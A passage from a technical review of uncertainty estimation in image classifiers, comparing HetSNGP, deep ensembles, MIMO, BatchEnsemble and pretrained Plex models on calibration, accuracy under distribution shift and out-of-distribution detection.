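Ensembling adds between 2.5 and 3.0 points whatever the output layer. HetSNGP's joint output layer adds 0.9 points to a plain ensemble, the same as it adds to a single plain network. The two gains are therefore almost exactly additive, which suggests they come from different sources. Someone who can train four networks gets most of the benefit by training four plain ones.

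The results also support combining the two uncertainties. The heteroscedastic ensemble is 1.6 points more accurate than the plain one on clean photographs, but no more accurate on corrupted ones. SNGP's output layer alone doesn't improve accuracy on corrupted photographs either. Only the ensemble with both improves on the plain ensemble's 44.9% accuracy there.

These runs have no error bars because repeating them would have taken too much computation. Fortuin and colleagues expect the errors to be not much larger than for single networks. If so, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 0.3 points for a single run and about 0.45 for the difference between two runs, so HetSNGP's lead of 0.9 points is about two standard deviations. Ensembles probably vary less than single networks because averaging cancels some of the randomness, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The small advantage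 in NLL over the SNGP ensemble (2.75 against 2.77) is well within the variation between runs.

A more serious problem is that the four ensembles may not be the same size. All six figures that Fortuin and colleagues report for the plain ensemble, and all six for the SNGP ensemble, are identical to those in the SNGP journal paper, where Liu and colleagues describe their deep ensemble as having ten members. If the figures come from ensembles of ten, HetSNGP was at a disadvantage with four networks, and its lead would be larger against ensembles of the same size.

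The heteroscedastic ensemble's results on clean photographs also match those Collier and colleagues published for four networks trained for 180 epochs. HetSNGP was trained for 270 epochs, so its 0.2-point lead over the heteroscedastic ensemble there could easily come from the longer training.

Collier and colleagues' own comparison shows how well label noise and ensembling work together on clean photographs:

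| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 76.1% | 0.943 | 0.039 |
| Four plain networks | 77.5% | 0.877 | 0.031 |
| One heteroscedastic network | 77.5% | 0.898 | 0.033 |
| Four heteroscedastic networks | 79.5% | 0.790 | 0.015 |

A single heteroscedastic network, which models label noise, is as accurate as an ensemble of four plain networks. Modelling label noise and ensembling each add 1.4 points of accuracy on their own, but together they add 3.4. Collier and colleagues suggest that heteroscedastic networks may differ more from one another than plain ones do, which would make averaging them more useful, but they do not report a measure of how much the networks differ.

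The heteroscedastic networks trained for 180 epochs and the plain ones for 90, which gave the plain networks their best likelihood on held-out images. In the ResNet-152 experiment, tripling the training time raised a plain network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the unequal training times probably explain little of the 2.0-point difference between the two ensembles.

Their plain ensemble of four is also less accurate than Fortuin and colleagues' ensemble (77.5% against 77.9%) and has a higher ECE. One would expect this if Fortuin and colleagues really used ten members, although other differences in training could produce the same gap.

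### When averaging makes calibration worse

Ensembling roughly halves the expected calibration error (ECE) of the plain and heteroscedastic networks, but it nearly triples SNGP's on clean photographs. Each cell in this table gives a single network's ECE, followed by the ensemble's.

| Method | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.033 → 0.017 | 0.096 → 0.047 |
| Heteroscedastic | 0.033 → 0.015 | 0.111 → 0.048 |
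| SNGP | 0.014 → 0.039 | 0.046 → 0.050 |
| HetSNGP | 0.033 → 0.028 | 0.085 → 0.044 |

Averaging lowers confidence whenever the networks disagree. The highest probability in the average cannot exceed the average of the highest probabilities:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_m(k)$$

At the same time, averaging usually raises accuracy. An overconfident network needs both changes, but a well-calibrated one becomes underconfident.

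Two networks can each be perfectly calibrated while their ensemble is not. Suppose they choose between two classes, and each is right on 80% of the pictures and always gives its chosen class a probability of 80%. They agree on 70% of the pictures and are both right on 65%. On the other 30%, exactly one of them is right. The ensemble averages their probabilities, so when they agree, its confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 93% (65/70). When they disagree, it gives each class 50%, which matches how often each network is right on those pictures. The ensemble's ECE is therefore 0.09, although each member's is zero.

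If both networks give their chosen class 93% instead, each has an ECE of 0.13 because it is still right only 80% of the time. Averaging now corrects this overconfidence, so the ensemble's confidence matches its accuracy almost exactly, both when the networks agree and when they disagree.

The ImageNet figures show that the SNGP ensemble is underconfident. The ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a single SNGP with an accuracy of 75.7% and an ECE of 0.014 has an average confidence of at most 77.1%. If the ensemble's members resemble that network, the ensemble's average confidence is also at most 77.1%, which is below its accuracy of 78.1%.

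Some of Liu and colleagues' other experiments show the same effect. On the bacterial DNA task, ensembling raised SNGP's ECE from 0.019 to 0.049. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions from several passes through one network with random units switched off, had a larger effect on CIFAR-100. It lowered the plain network's ECE from 0.107 to 0.031 but raised SNGP's from 0.030 to 0.128.

Fitting a temperature to the averaged prediction on held-out data easily corrects the ensemble's low confidence, at least on familiar images. Even before this correction, the SNGP ensemble has a better NLL than a single SNGP, 0.851 against 0.947 on clean ImageNet, so its predictions are more informative despite being underconfident. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study by Rahaman and Thiery, which found that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Part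 of a plain ensemble's advantage is therefore a correction that fitting a single temperature could also provide.

### Distance and disagreement detect different images

Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments compare ensembles of ten Wide ResNets with a single SNGP. The AUROC columns show how well each method detects SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-10 objects as out-of-distribution.

| Network | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
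|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SNGP | 55.3% | 0.060 | 1.92 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ten plain networks | 57.6% | 0.146 | 2.08 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ten SNGPs | 58.2% | 0.064 | 1.75 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

A single SNGP model has better NLL and ECE on corrupted images than an ensemble of ten plain networks, with about a tenth of the compute. The ensemble is more accurate, and it is also better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution, where distance awareness hardly helps. For images of house numbers, ensembling plain networks raises the AUROC by only 0.013, which is within the variation between runs and far less than SNGP's gain.

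A plausible explanation is that CIFAR-10 images lie close to the training data, so distance does little to distinguish them, but several networks can still disagree about them. Combining the methods keeps most of the advantages of each. Liu and colleagues write that ensembling SNGPs improves every metric, but on CIFAR-100 it slightly worsens ECE on corrupted images and the detection of house numbers. Neither change is larger than the variation between runs.

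An ensemble also has any weakness that all its members share. This is why the ensemble of ten plain networks in Liu and colleagues' half-moons test was still confident far from the data, and why adding more networks of the same kind would not have changed this.

Data augmentation still improves accuracy on corrupted images far more than ensembling does. On corrupted CIFAR-100, a single plain network trained with AugMix is almost nine points more accurate than the ensemble of ten plain networks.

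### Ensembles at the cost of one network

Several methods are designed to give the benefit of an ensemble without training separate networks. MIMO (multi-input multi-output), which Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains several predictors inside one network. During training, the network receives several unrelated images at once and predicts each one's label with a separate output. This pushes it to develop partly independent subnetworks. At test time, the network receives the same image in every input slot, and its outputs are averaged. Only the first and last layers have to grow, so the amount of computation hardly changes.

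Fortuin and colleagues tested MIMO on its own with a ResNet-50 and ten runs, and reported the results in the appendix:

| Test images | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy compared with one HetSNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 0.90 | 0.039 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 44.0% | 2.98 | 0.101 | +1.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.3% | 7.78 | 0.432 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 24.5% | 5.85 | 0.248 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.4% | 1.54 | 0.085 | +0.7 |

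MIMO models neither label noise nor distance, yet it is more accurate than HetSNGP on every set except ImageNet-A, whose results are the hardest to interpret. Its 1.2-point lead on ImageNet-C is almost four times the combined standard error. Prediction takes 0.040 milliseconds per image with MIMO, the same as with a plain network, and 0.045 with HetSNGP using 100 draws.

However, MIMO is less well calibrated than a real ensemble. Its ECE on ImageNet-C is 0.101, about the same as a single plain network's, while the plain ensemble's is 0.047. MIMO achieves 2.1 of the ensemble's 3.0-point gain in accuracy but none of its improvement in ECE. HetSNGP has a lower ECE than MIMO on all five sets, and a much lower NLL on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Because the two methods have complementary strengths, combining them is attractive. Fortuin and colleagues proposed this, hoping to keep the ensemble's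 gains with a fraction of the computing resources, but did not test it.

BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Each member $m$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_m$ and $s_m$, and uses the matrix

$$W_m = W \odot (r_m s_m^\top)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For an input $h$ this is the same as computing $r_m \odot \bigl(W(s_m \odot h)\bigr)$. A member can therefore strengthen or weaken each number that enters or leaves the layer, but it has to use the shared weights in between. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has about two million weights and each member adds only 3,048.

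BatchEnsemble may give its members too little freedom to differ. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues, which found that the members make nearly identical predictions, so the method behaves more like one network than an ensemble. The shared weights dominate training, so the method detects OOD images poorly. In the snow leopard example, all members would probably rely on the same clue.

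To save compute, a snapshot ensemble collects several versions of one network during a single training run, but these versions usually stay in the same valley of the loss landscape. Methods that keep several independent training runs, such as MultiSWAG, recover much more of a deep ensemble's benefit but require most of its training compute.

### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that an ensemble beats its individual members, but dispute that it offers anything a larger single network can't. Their argument covers both uncertainty and robustness.

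The first part concerns disagreement. Let $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits into two terms:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_k \text{Var}_m\bigl(p_m(k)\bigr)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty of the members}}$$

Abe and colleagues confirmed that disagreement among an ensemble's members is usually larger on shifted images, and many researchers treat it as a warning that an image is unfamiliar. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same, so it carried little separate information about unfamiliarity. They tested ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each with five members. The extra disagreement on shifted images therefore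 comes with higher uncertainty in the individual networks, and a single network's uncertainty also reflects the shift.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 also tended to occur on the same images. The correlation between these gains was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality.

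The second part relies on the fact that ordinary networks lie close to a straight line when their accuracy on shifted images is plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones. A method has "effective robustness" only if it lies above this line, meaning it does better on shifted images than its accuracy on familiar images predicts. Abe and colleagues plotted ensembles alongside 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and the ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. The result was similar for the NLL and the Brier score, for ensembles that mixed architectures, and for MIMO, BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo dropout.

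This makes the HetSNGP ensemble's results harder to interpret. The HetSNGP ensemble keeps 57.5% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C and the plain ensemble keeps 57.6%, so by this rough measure the joint output layer makes the ensemble more accurate without making it more robust. If Abe and colleagues are right, a larger plain network with the same clean accuracy would do about as well on ImageNet-C, but Fortuin and colleagues did not include one.

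The case against ensembles leaves open whether disagreement among networks helps to detect pictures of unknown classes, because all of Abe and colleagues' shifted test sets keep the original classes. Liu and colleagues' ensemble of ten plain networks improved detection of CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.795 to 0.814, but nobody compared it with one larger network on that task.

Doubling the width of every layer in a network roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the larger network needs about as much memory as an ensemble of four. Gillis and Trappenberg summarise Abe and colleagues as finding that much of an ensemble's benefit is available with fewer resources, but the comparison of the ResNet-18s with the wider network matched their performance, not the resources they used. Abe and colleagues recommend choosing according to the available budget. They also concede that training a single network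 to match an ensemble can be difficult, whereas ensembling reliably improves almost any network.

Four years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still rank deep ensembles first for the quality of their uncertainty estimates and list the objection as a caution. Both positions can be right, because an ensemble may be the most dependable way to get good probabilities even if its members' disagreement adds little to what a good single network provides.

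### Why disagreement shrinks in large models

Disagreement can also disappear because of how an ensemble is built, even if its members have learned nothing more. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. As these smaller ensembles grow, their average predictions converge, and the mutual information between the label and the choice of ensemble falls towards zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

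Suppose half of all trained networks give two classes 0.99 and 0.01 for an image, and the other half give the reverse. The mutual information for single networks is then 0.92 bits, as in the earlier example with two models. If we group the networks at random into ensembles of 16, most ensembles contain roughly equal numbers of both kinds and predict close to 50/50. The mutual information for these ensembles is only about 0.04 bits. The total uncertainty is still one bit, but nearly all of it now counts as data uncertainty, as if the image showed a terrier with hidden ears.

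Kirsch showed the effect with 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When he grouped them into larger ensembles, the mutual information on images of house numbers collapsed, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly fell.

He suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network, because its layers add up the contributions of many units much as an ensemble averages many predictions. In his experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with one another while their accuracy stayed about the same. They were still slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing. The AUROC could improve because it depends only on the order of the scores, and disagreement shrank on familiar images too.

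Some theory supports this explanation. Under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their random initialization, so an ensemble of them would have no disagreement. Kirsch calls the link to real networks speculative and says that other explanations might fit his results. He also split large networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, into smaller sub-models and recovered some of the lost disagreement. This supports his explanation, although the sub-models may also disagree because each one is a worse classifier than the whole network.

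Kirsch's explanation fits well with Abe and colleagues' results, because if a wide network already averages over many internal predictors, it should match an ensemble of smaller networks. The explanation would also account for why larger models, such as the pretrained Plex models of 2022, tend to have better uncertainty estimates overall while the disagreement between them becomes a poorer measure of model uncertainty.

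The same problem arises in a HetSNGP ensemble of any size, because each member already averages over many draws of its output weights. If $m$ stands for the choice of member and $\beta$ for its output weights, the model uncertainty is

$$I(y; m, \beta) = I(y; m) + I(y; \beta \mid m)$$

The first term measures how much the members' averaged predictions differ, and the second measures how much each member's predictions vary with its output weights. Comparing only the four averaged predictions gives the first term but misses the second, which comes from SNGP's distance-aware layer. If all four members gave nearly uniform predictions for an image far from the training data, the first term would be close to zero.

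## Do the gains carry over to large pretrained models?

Many researchers now fine-tune an image classifier instead of training one from scratch. They take a large network pretrained on millions or billions of images and train it further on their own classes. Such a network already makes fewer mistakes on damaged and unusual photographs, so a special output layer has less to improve. Fortuin and colleagues tested HetSNGP with a newer architecture and a larger dataset. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added several uncertainty methods to pretrained image networks with up to 325 million parameters.

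### Training on 21,843 classes

Fortuin and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for 90 epochs on ImageNet-21k, then tested it on ImageNet and its variants without fine-tuning. They could do this because the 21,843 training classes include all but one of ImageNet's 1,000. They compared only the predictions for those classes and gave the missing one a probability of zero, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.1 percentage points.

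The table shows averages over five runs. An ImageNet-21k image can have several labels, so the first column gives the share of images for which the model's top prediction is one of those labels.

| Network | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.1% | 80.0% | 60.3% | 14.9% | 31.1% | 69.4% |
| Heteroscedastic | 48.0% | 79.6% | 59.0% | 13.2% | 30.0% | 68.7% |
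| SNGP | 46.8% | 79.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% | 32.8% | 69.6% |
| HetSNGP | 47.7% | 80.6% | 61.3% | 17.2% | 33.6% | 70.5% |

HetSNGP is the most accurate network on all five ImageNet test sets. It beats the plain network by 1.0 point on ImageNet-C and 2.3 points on ImageNet-A, compared with gains of 0.9 and 1.0 points for the ResNet-50. Its leads on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 are about three times their standard errors, but its 0.7-point lead over SNGP on ImageNet-A is within the standard error.

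The ImageNet-A result is easier to interpret here than it was for the ResNet-50 networks, because none of the four transformers is more similar than the others to the ResNet-50s used to filter the set. HetSNGP correctly classifies about 170 more of the 7,500 photographs than the plain transformer does, and SNGP about 120 more.

The heteroscedastic classifier is the best of the four on ImageNet-21k and the worst on every other test. Modelling label noise in the plain network lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.3 points, and replacing the output layer with SNGP's lowers it by 0.1, but doing both raises it by 1.0. The combination therefore scores 2.4 points higher than it would if the two effects simply added up. For the ResNet-50 this difference was only 0.3 points, so at first sight the ImageNet-C result is the best evidence that the two methods complement each other.

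### What could explain the gain?

SNGP's variance can't explain this result, because Fortuin and colleagues used only the single best-fitting set of output weights to make predictions in this experiment. They also left out spectral normalisation, which they found unnecessary for this architecture. The only part of SNGP they kept was a layer of fixed random cosines followed by trained weights.

That layer may still help, since SNGP without its variance beats the plain transformer by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.7 on ImageNet-R. The cosines limit the size of the logits and change how the hidden layers learn, which may act as regularisation. That would be useful, but it would not make the network's uncertainty increase with an image's distance from the training data.

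HetSNGP also used a temperature of 1.5, while the heteroscedastic classifier used 0.4. Fortuin and colleagues call 1.5 the optimal value for HetSNGP, so they probably tuned each method separately. That compares the best version of each fairly, but it doesn't show whether the cosine layer or the temperature causes the difference under shift. In their ResNet-50 experiments, increasing HetSNGP's temperature from 0.4 to 1.25 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.2%. On the same test images, the HetSNGP transformer leads the heteroscedastic one by 1.0 point. Temperature could therefore account for most of that lead, though the leads on the other four sets are larger, at 1.8 to 4.0 points.

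The earlier two-class approximation may explain why a low temperature would hurt on unfamiliar images. All four transformers have sigmoid outputs, so the approximation also gives the probability of each class here, using that class's own mean logit and noise variance.

Suppose the right class has a mean logit of 3 and a noise variance of 4, and a wrong class has a mean of 2 and no noise.

| Temperature | Right class | Wrong class |
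|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The top-ranked class depends mainly on the noise at the low temperature and on the means at the higher temperature. Training does not control the noise on unfamiliar images, so a ranking that depends heavily on it is riskier on those images. The example shows only how the harm could arise, because a network can partly undo the effect of a temperature by rescaling its logits during training.

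Training a heteroscedastic classifier with a temperature of 1.5 and a HetSNGP with a temperature of 0.4 would help to separate these explanations. If the heteroscedastic classifier matched HetSNGP on ImageNet-C, the cosine layer would explain little of the gain. The paper reports only accuracy for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether HetSNGP improves calibration or the detection of unknown classes at this scale.

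### Is ImageNet unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet-21k?

Fortuin and colleagues list all five test sets as OOD, including ordinary ImageNet. But a typical ImageNet photograph does not meet their own definition of OOD, because the process that produced ImageNet-21k could plausibly have produced it too. Tran and colleagues suggest the same based on their experiments on learning from few labels, where networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did better on ImageNet than networks pretrained on the much larger JFT. They suspect this is because ImageNet is more "in-distribution" for ImageNet-21k.

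ImageNet-21k and ImageNet have different sets of classes, which may be why the heteroscedastic classifier loses its lead on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-21k has general classes as well as specific ones. If a photograph is labelled only "Norwich terrier" and a network assigns 0.45 to "dog", 0.35 to "Norwich terrier" and 0.20 to "Norfolk terrier", the network is wrong on ImageNet-21k but right on ImageNet, which has no "dog" class. Learning how annotators choose between general and specific names therefore improves a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-21k but doesn't help on ImageNet.

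ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are still reasonable tests of how the networks handle unusual images, although a collection of 12.8 million pictures may contain similar ones. The ImageNet column mainly shows how well the networks transfer to a shorter list of classes.

### How much comes from data and scale?

The two sets of experiments by Fortuin and colleagues also let us roughly compare improving the output layer with changing the rest of the system. The table shows results for the plain ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the plain transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. The last column shows what HetSNGP adds to that transformer.

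| Test images | Plain ResNet-50 | Plain transformer | Gain from network and data | Further gain from HetSNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 80.0% | +4.1 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 41.9% | 60.3% | +18.4 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.6% | 14.9% | +14.3 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.9% | 31.1% | +8.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.8% | 69.4% | +5.6 | +1.1 |

On ImageNet-C, the gain from the new network and data is 18 times the gain from HetSNGP. The plain transformer keeps 75% of its ImageNet accuracy on the corrupted images, while the ResNet-50 keeps 55%. The architecture, the loss and the training data all changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. Part of the gain on ImageNet-A also comes from the filtering, which lowered the ResNet-50's score.

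Tran and colleagues varied network size and pretraining data separately. Larger networks did better on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and so did networks pretrained on JFT instead of ImageNet-21k. Across their image networks, training loss on JFT had a correlation of −0.98 with an average of all 139 performance measures, but only −0.76 with the uncertainty measures alone. Calibration followed pretraining performance less closely than most other measures did.

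### Plex: an ensemble and a noise layer on a pretrained network

Plex stands for "pretrained large model extensions". Tran and colleagues built one version for images, ViT-Plex, and one for text. They wanted a single network that would do well on many tasks without special adjustment, and tested it on 40 datasets. For images, they started from vision transformers with 22, 87 or 325 million parameters and tried three additions:

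- BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, in the last two blocks of the network;
- SNGP's Gaussian process output layer, without spectral normalisation;
- the heteroscedastic output layer of Collier and colleagues.

They dropped spectral normalisation because, in their view, a pretrained network's features already reflect meaningful distances between images.

ViT-Plex combines BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer, because this pair had the best average rank over the 139 measures. Like HetSNGP, it covers both kinds of uncertainty, but it uses BatchEnsemble for model uncertainty. The text version of Plex combines BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian process layer instead. The image networks in the Plex detection tests have either the Gaussian process layer or the heteroscedastic layer, never both, so Plex is not a test of HetSNGP.

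Tran and colleagues also compared adding each method from the start with adding it only for fine-tuning. BatchEnsemble worked better when the network also had it during pretraining. The two output layers worked about as well when added only for fine-tuning, so they can be added to a downloaded pretrained network without repeating its training. A heteroscedastic layer during pretraining improved performance on JFT but not on ImageNet-21k. HET-XL's gain with a transformer on ImageNet-21k was also only 0.2 points, so the 0.9-point gain that Fortuin and colleagues found on that dataset may not be typical.

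Calibration still improves after pretraining. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ViT-Plex has roughly half the ECE of a plain pretrained network, though the errors are already small, at less than 0.025. On six other test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, it lowers the average ECE by about 0.03. These comparisons don't show how much each of the two additions contributes.

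The heteroscedastic layer also brings the predictions closer to the judgements of human annotators. Tran and colleagues used individual ratings from an earlier relabelling of ImageNet's validation images to estimate how people's answers split for each image. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this split and the network's probabilities. Adding the heteroscedastic layer to the plain network lowered the divergence, and only a deep ensemble came closer to the human split than ViT-Plex. ViT-Plex did less well on CIFAR-10H, where each image has more than 50 human labels on average. In the ImageNet relabelling, no person rated an image again if several existing classifiers all agreed with its original label, and Tran and colleagues counted such images as unanimous. Their estimates would therefore miss any confusion that people share with those classifiers.

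### Eye scans from another country

Medical images are a harder test, because a network learns little about them from web photographs. Tran and colleagues trained networks to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from scans of patients in the United States. They then tested the networks on further American scans and on scans from India, taken with different equipment. The table compares their largest networks with the best earlier results from ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch.

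| Network | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | NLL, US | NLL, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 86.8% | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Best ResNet-50 ensemble | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Plain transformer, JFT | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ViT-Plex, JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Plain transformer, ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 87.2% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| ViT-Plex, ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 88.4% | 0.28 | 0.44 |

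On the American scans, pretraining gives no advantage over the ResNet-50s. On the Indian scans, the plain transformer pretrained on JFT is less accurate than the ResNet-50s but has about half their NLL. The Plex additions raise the transformer's accuracy by 3.3 points, making it more accurate than the ResNet-50 ensemble. Evidently, uncertainty methods can still make a substantial difference when the task is far from the pretraining data.

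A hospital could use such a network to diagnose the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to a doctor. If the uncertainty were reliable, accuracy on the remaining scans would rise steadily as the network referred more scans. On the Indian scans, accuracy fell beyond a certain point for all the networks, because some of their most confident diagnoses were wrong. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, a transformer with only the heteroscedastic layer did best on these scans, with an accuracy of 91.2% averaged over all possible shares of referred scans. ViT-Plex reached 90.4% and the plain network 89.5%. Adding the Gaussian process layer brought no improvement, with an accuracy of 89.4%.

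### Detecting unknown classes after pretraining

Pretraining improves detection more than any output layer does. Liu and colleagues' plain network, trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch, detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of about 0.80. Tran and colleagues got 0.929 with a plain pretrained transformer and 0.954 with ViT-Plex. The choice of score also matters more than the output layer. All the networks in the table are large transformers pretrained on JFT. Those fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 are tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images, and those fine-tuned on ImageNet are tested on detecting the scenes in Places365.

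| Network | CIFAR-10, top probability | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | Places365, top probability | Places365, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.929 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.880 |
| Gaussian process layer | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.824 | 0.877 |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| ViT-Plex | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

With the top softmax probability as the score, the heteroscedastic layer raises the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images by 0.019. With the Mahalanobis distance between features, the plain network is almost as good as the best of the others. The Gaussian process layer, the one that should respond to distance, lowers the AUROC slightly in every column.

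On Places365, the plain network with the largest logit as its score beats ViT-Plex with any score. ViT-Plex's best result there is 0.857, using entropy. For the heteroscedastic layer and ViT-Plex, the largest logit gives exactly the same AUROC as the top probability. This is probably because these networks average probabilities over many draws or members, and the program then takes the logarithm of that average as the logit. This logit ranks the images in the same order as the probability, so the information in the overall size of the original logits is lost.

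The out-of-distribution images in these tests may not be new to a pretrained network. CIFAR-10's trucks and horses belong to none of the CIFAR-100 classes, but a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly processed many of both, so its features can separate them from the CIFAR-100 classes. Tran and colleagues found that AUROC in such tests had a correlation of 0.99 with performance on the pretraining data, and suggest that good prediction may matter more here than good uncertainty estimates. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the network would flag an object as out-of-distribution if it was also missing from the pretraining data.

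### Backbones that stay frozen

Some users keep the pretrained network, or backbone, fixed and fit only something small on top of its features. Tran and colleagues tried this on ViT-Plex without any fine-tuning, using the Mahalanobis distance to the CIFAR-100 classes.

| Pretraining | Distance | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFT | Ordinary | 0.690 | 0.586 |
| JFT | Relative | 0.821 | 0.875 |
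| ImageNet-21k | Ordinary | 0.902 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-21k | Relative | 0.915 | 0.932 |

These results qualify the claim that pretraining makes spectral normalisation unnecessary. Features from ImageNet-21k provide a useful distance without further training. But features from JFT, a far larger image dataset, place many images of house numbers closer to the CIFAR-100 classes than CIFAR-100's own images. Relative distance corrects much of this, so the frozen features contain the information needed to tell the two datasets apart, but the ordinary distance can be misleading. An output layer that relies on ordinary distance may have the same problem.

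Frozen backbones also make it possible to learn from very few labels. Tran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from 1 to 25 images per class. Pretraining with BatchEnsemble made the features noticeably better for detecting unknown classes, but calibration was about the same for every pretraining method they tried. A classifier trained on so few examples should be very uncertain, and they describe calibration in this setting as an unsolved problem.

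Another option is the last-layer Laplace approximation, which Mucsányi and colleagues include among their methods. It computes the uncertainty of the output weights after training, so it can be added to a finished network without changing the backbone. It in effect treats the output weights as SNGP does, but without the cosine transformation, and it too depends on how well the frozen features separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

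### Ensembles that share a pretrained network

Ensembles are harder to build from pretrained networks, because few people can afford to repeat the pretraining several times. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network is cheaper. Tran and colleagues compared the two approaches with four plain transformers, and scored them on scales from 0 to 100 that average many measures.

| Networks | Prediction score | Uncertainty score |
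|---|---|---|
| One | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| Four, fine-tuned from one pretrained network | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Four, pretrained separately | 92.0 | 93.4 |

When the members of an ensemble share one pretrained network, the ensemble loses about two thirds of its gain in prediction and over four fifths of its gain in uncertainty estimation. The members start fine-tuning from the same weights, so they probably stay in the same valley of the loss landscape and make similar mistakes. Some tasks lose less of the gain. For detecting CIFAR-10 images, ensembling raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.940 with shared pretraining and to 0.946 with separate pretraining.

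One larger network is often a better use of the same computing time than an ensemble of smaller ones. Each step up in size, from 22 million to 87 million to 325 million parameters, takes about four times as much computation, and the larger network tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch, and is why Tran and colleagues chose BatchEnsemble, which adds very little computation.

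The most recent broad comparison of uncertainty methods used a smaller network. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which is about the size of the smallest ViT-Plex, as part of *probly*, a software library with its own benchmark. When the least certain predictions could be withheld, a single ordinary network did almost as well as the best methods. A deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network at detecting images very different from ImageNet's. Posterior Network was among the worst methods in both tests. So uncertainty methods can still help with detection at this size, but the benchmark can't show whether the advantage would remain in a network more than ten times as large.

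## Do these methods really separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

The benchmarks that Fortuin and colleagues used test whether modelling both uncertainties improves a classifier's predictions, but not whether HetSNGP attributes the uncertainty about an image to the right source. Accuracy, NLL, ECE and the out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores all depend only on the averaged class probabilities, so relabelling HetSNGP's model variance as label noise would leave every figure in those comparisons unchanged.

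Users need separate estimates of model and data uncertainty if they want to act on the source of the doubt. High model uncertainty is a reason to collect more images of the same kind, while high data uncertainty is a reason to take another photograph or ask a better-qualified annotator. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call two estimates disentangled if each rises with its own kind of uncertainty and is only weakly related to the other kind. Both conditions are necessary, because a random number is unrelated to label noise but doesn't measure model uncertainty.

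### Other ways to get two numbers

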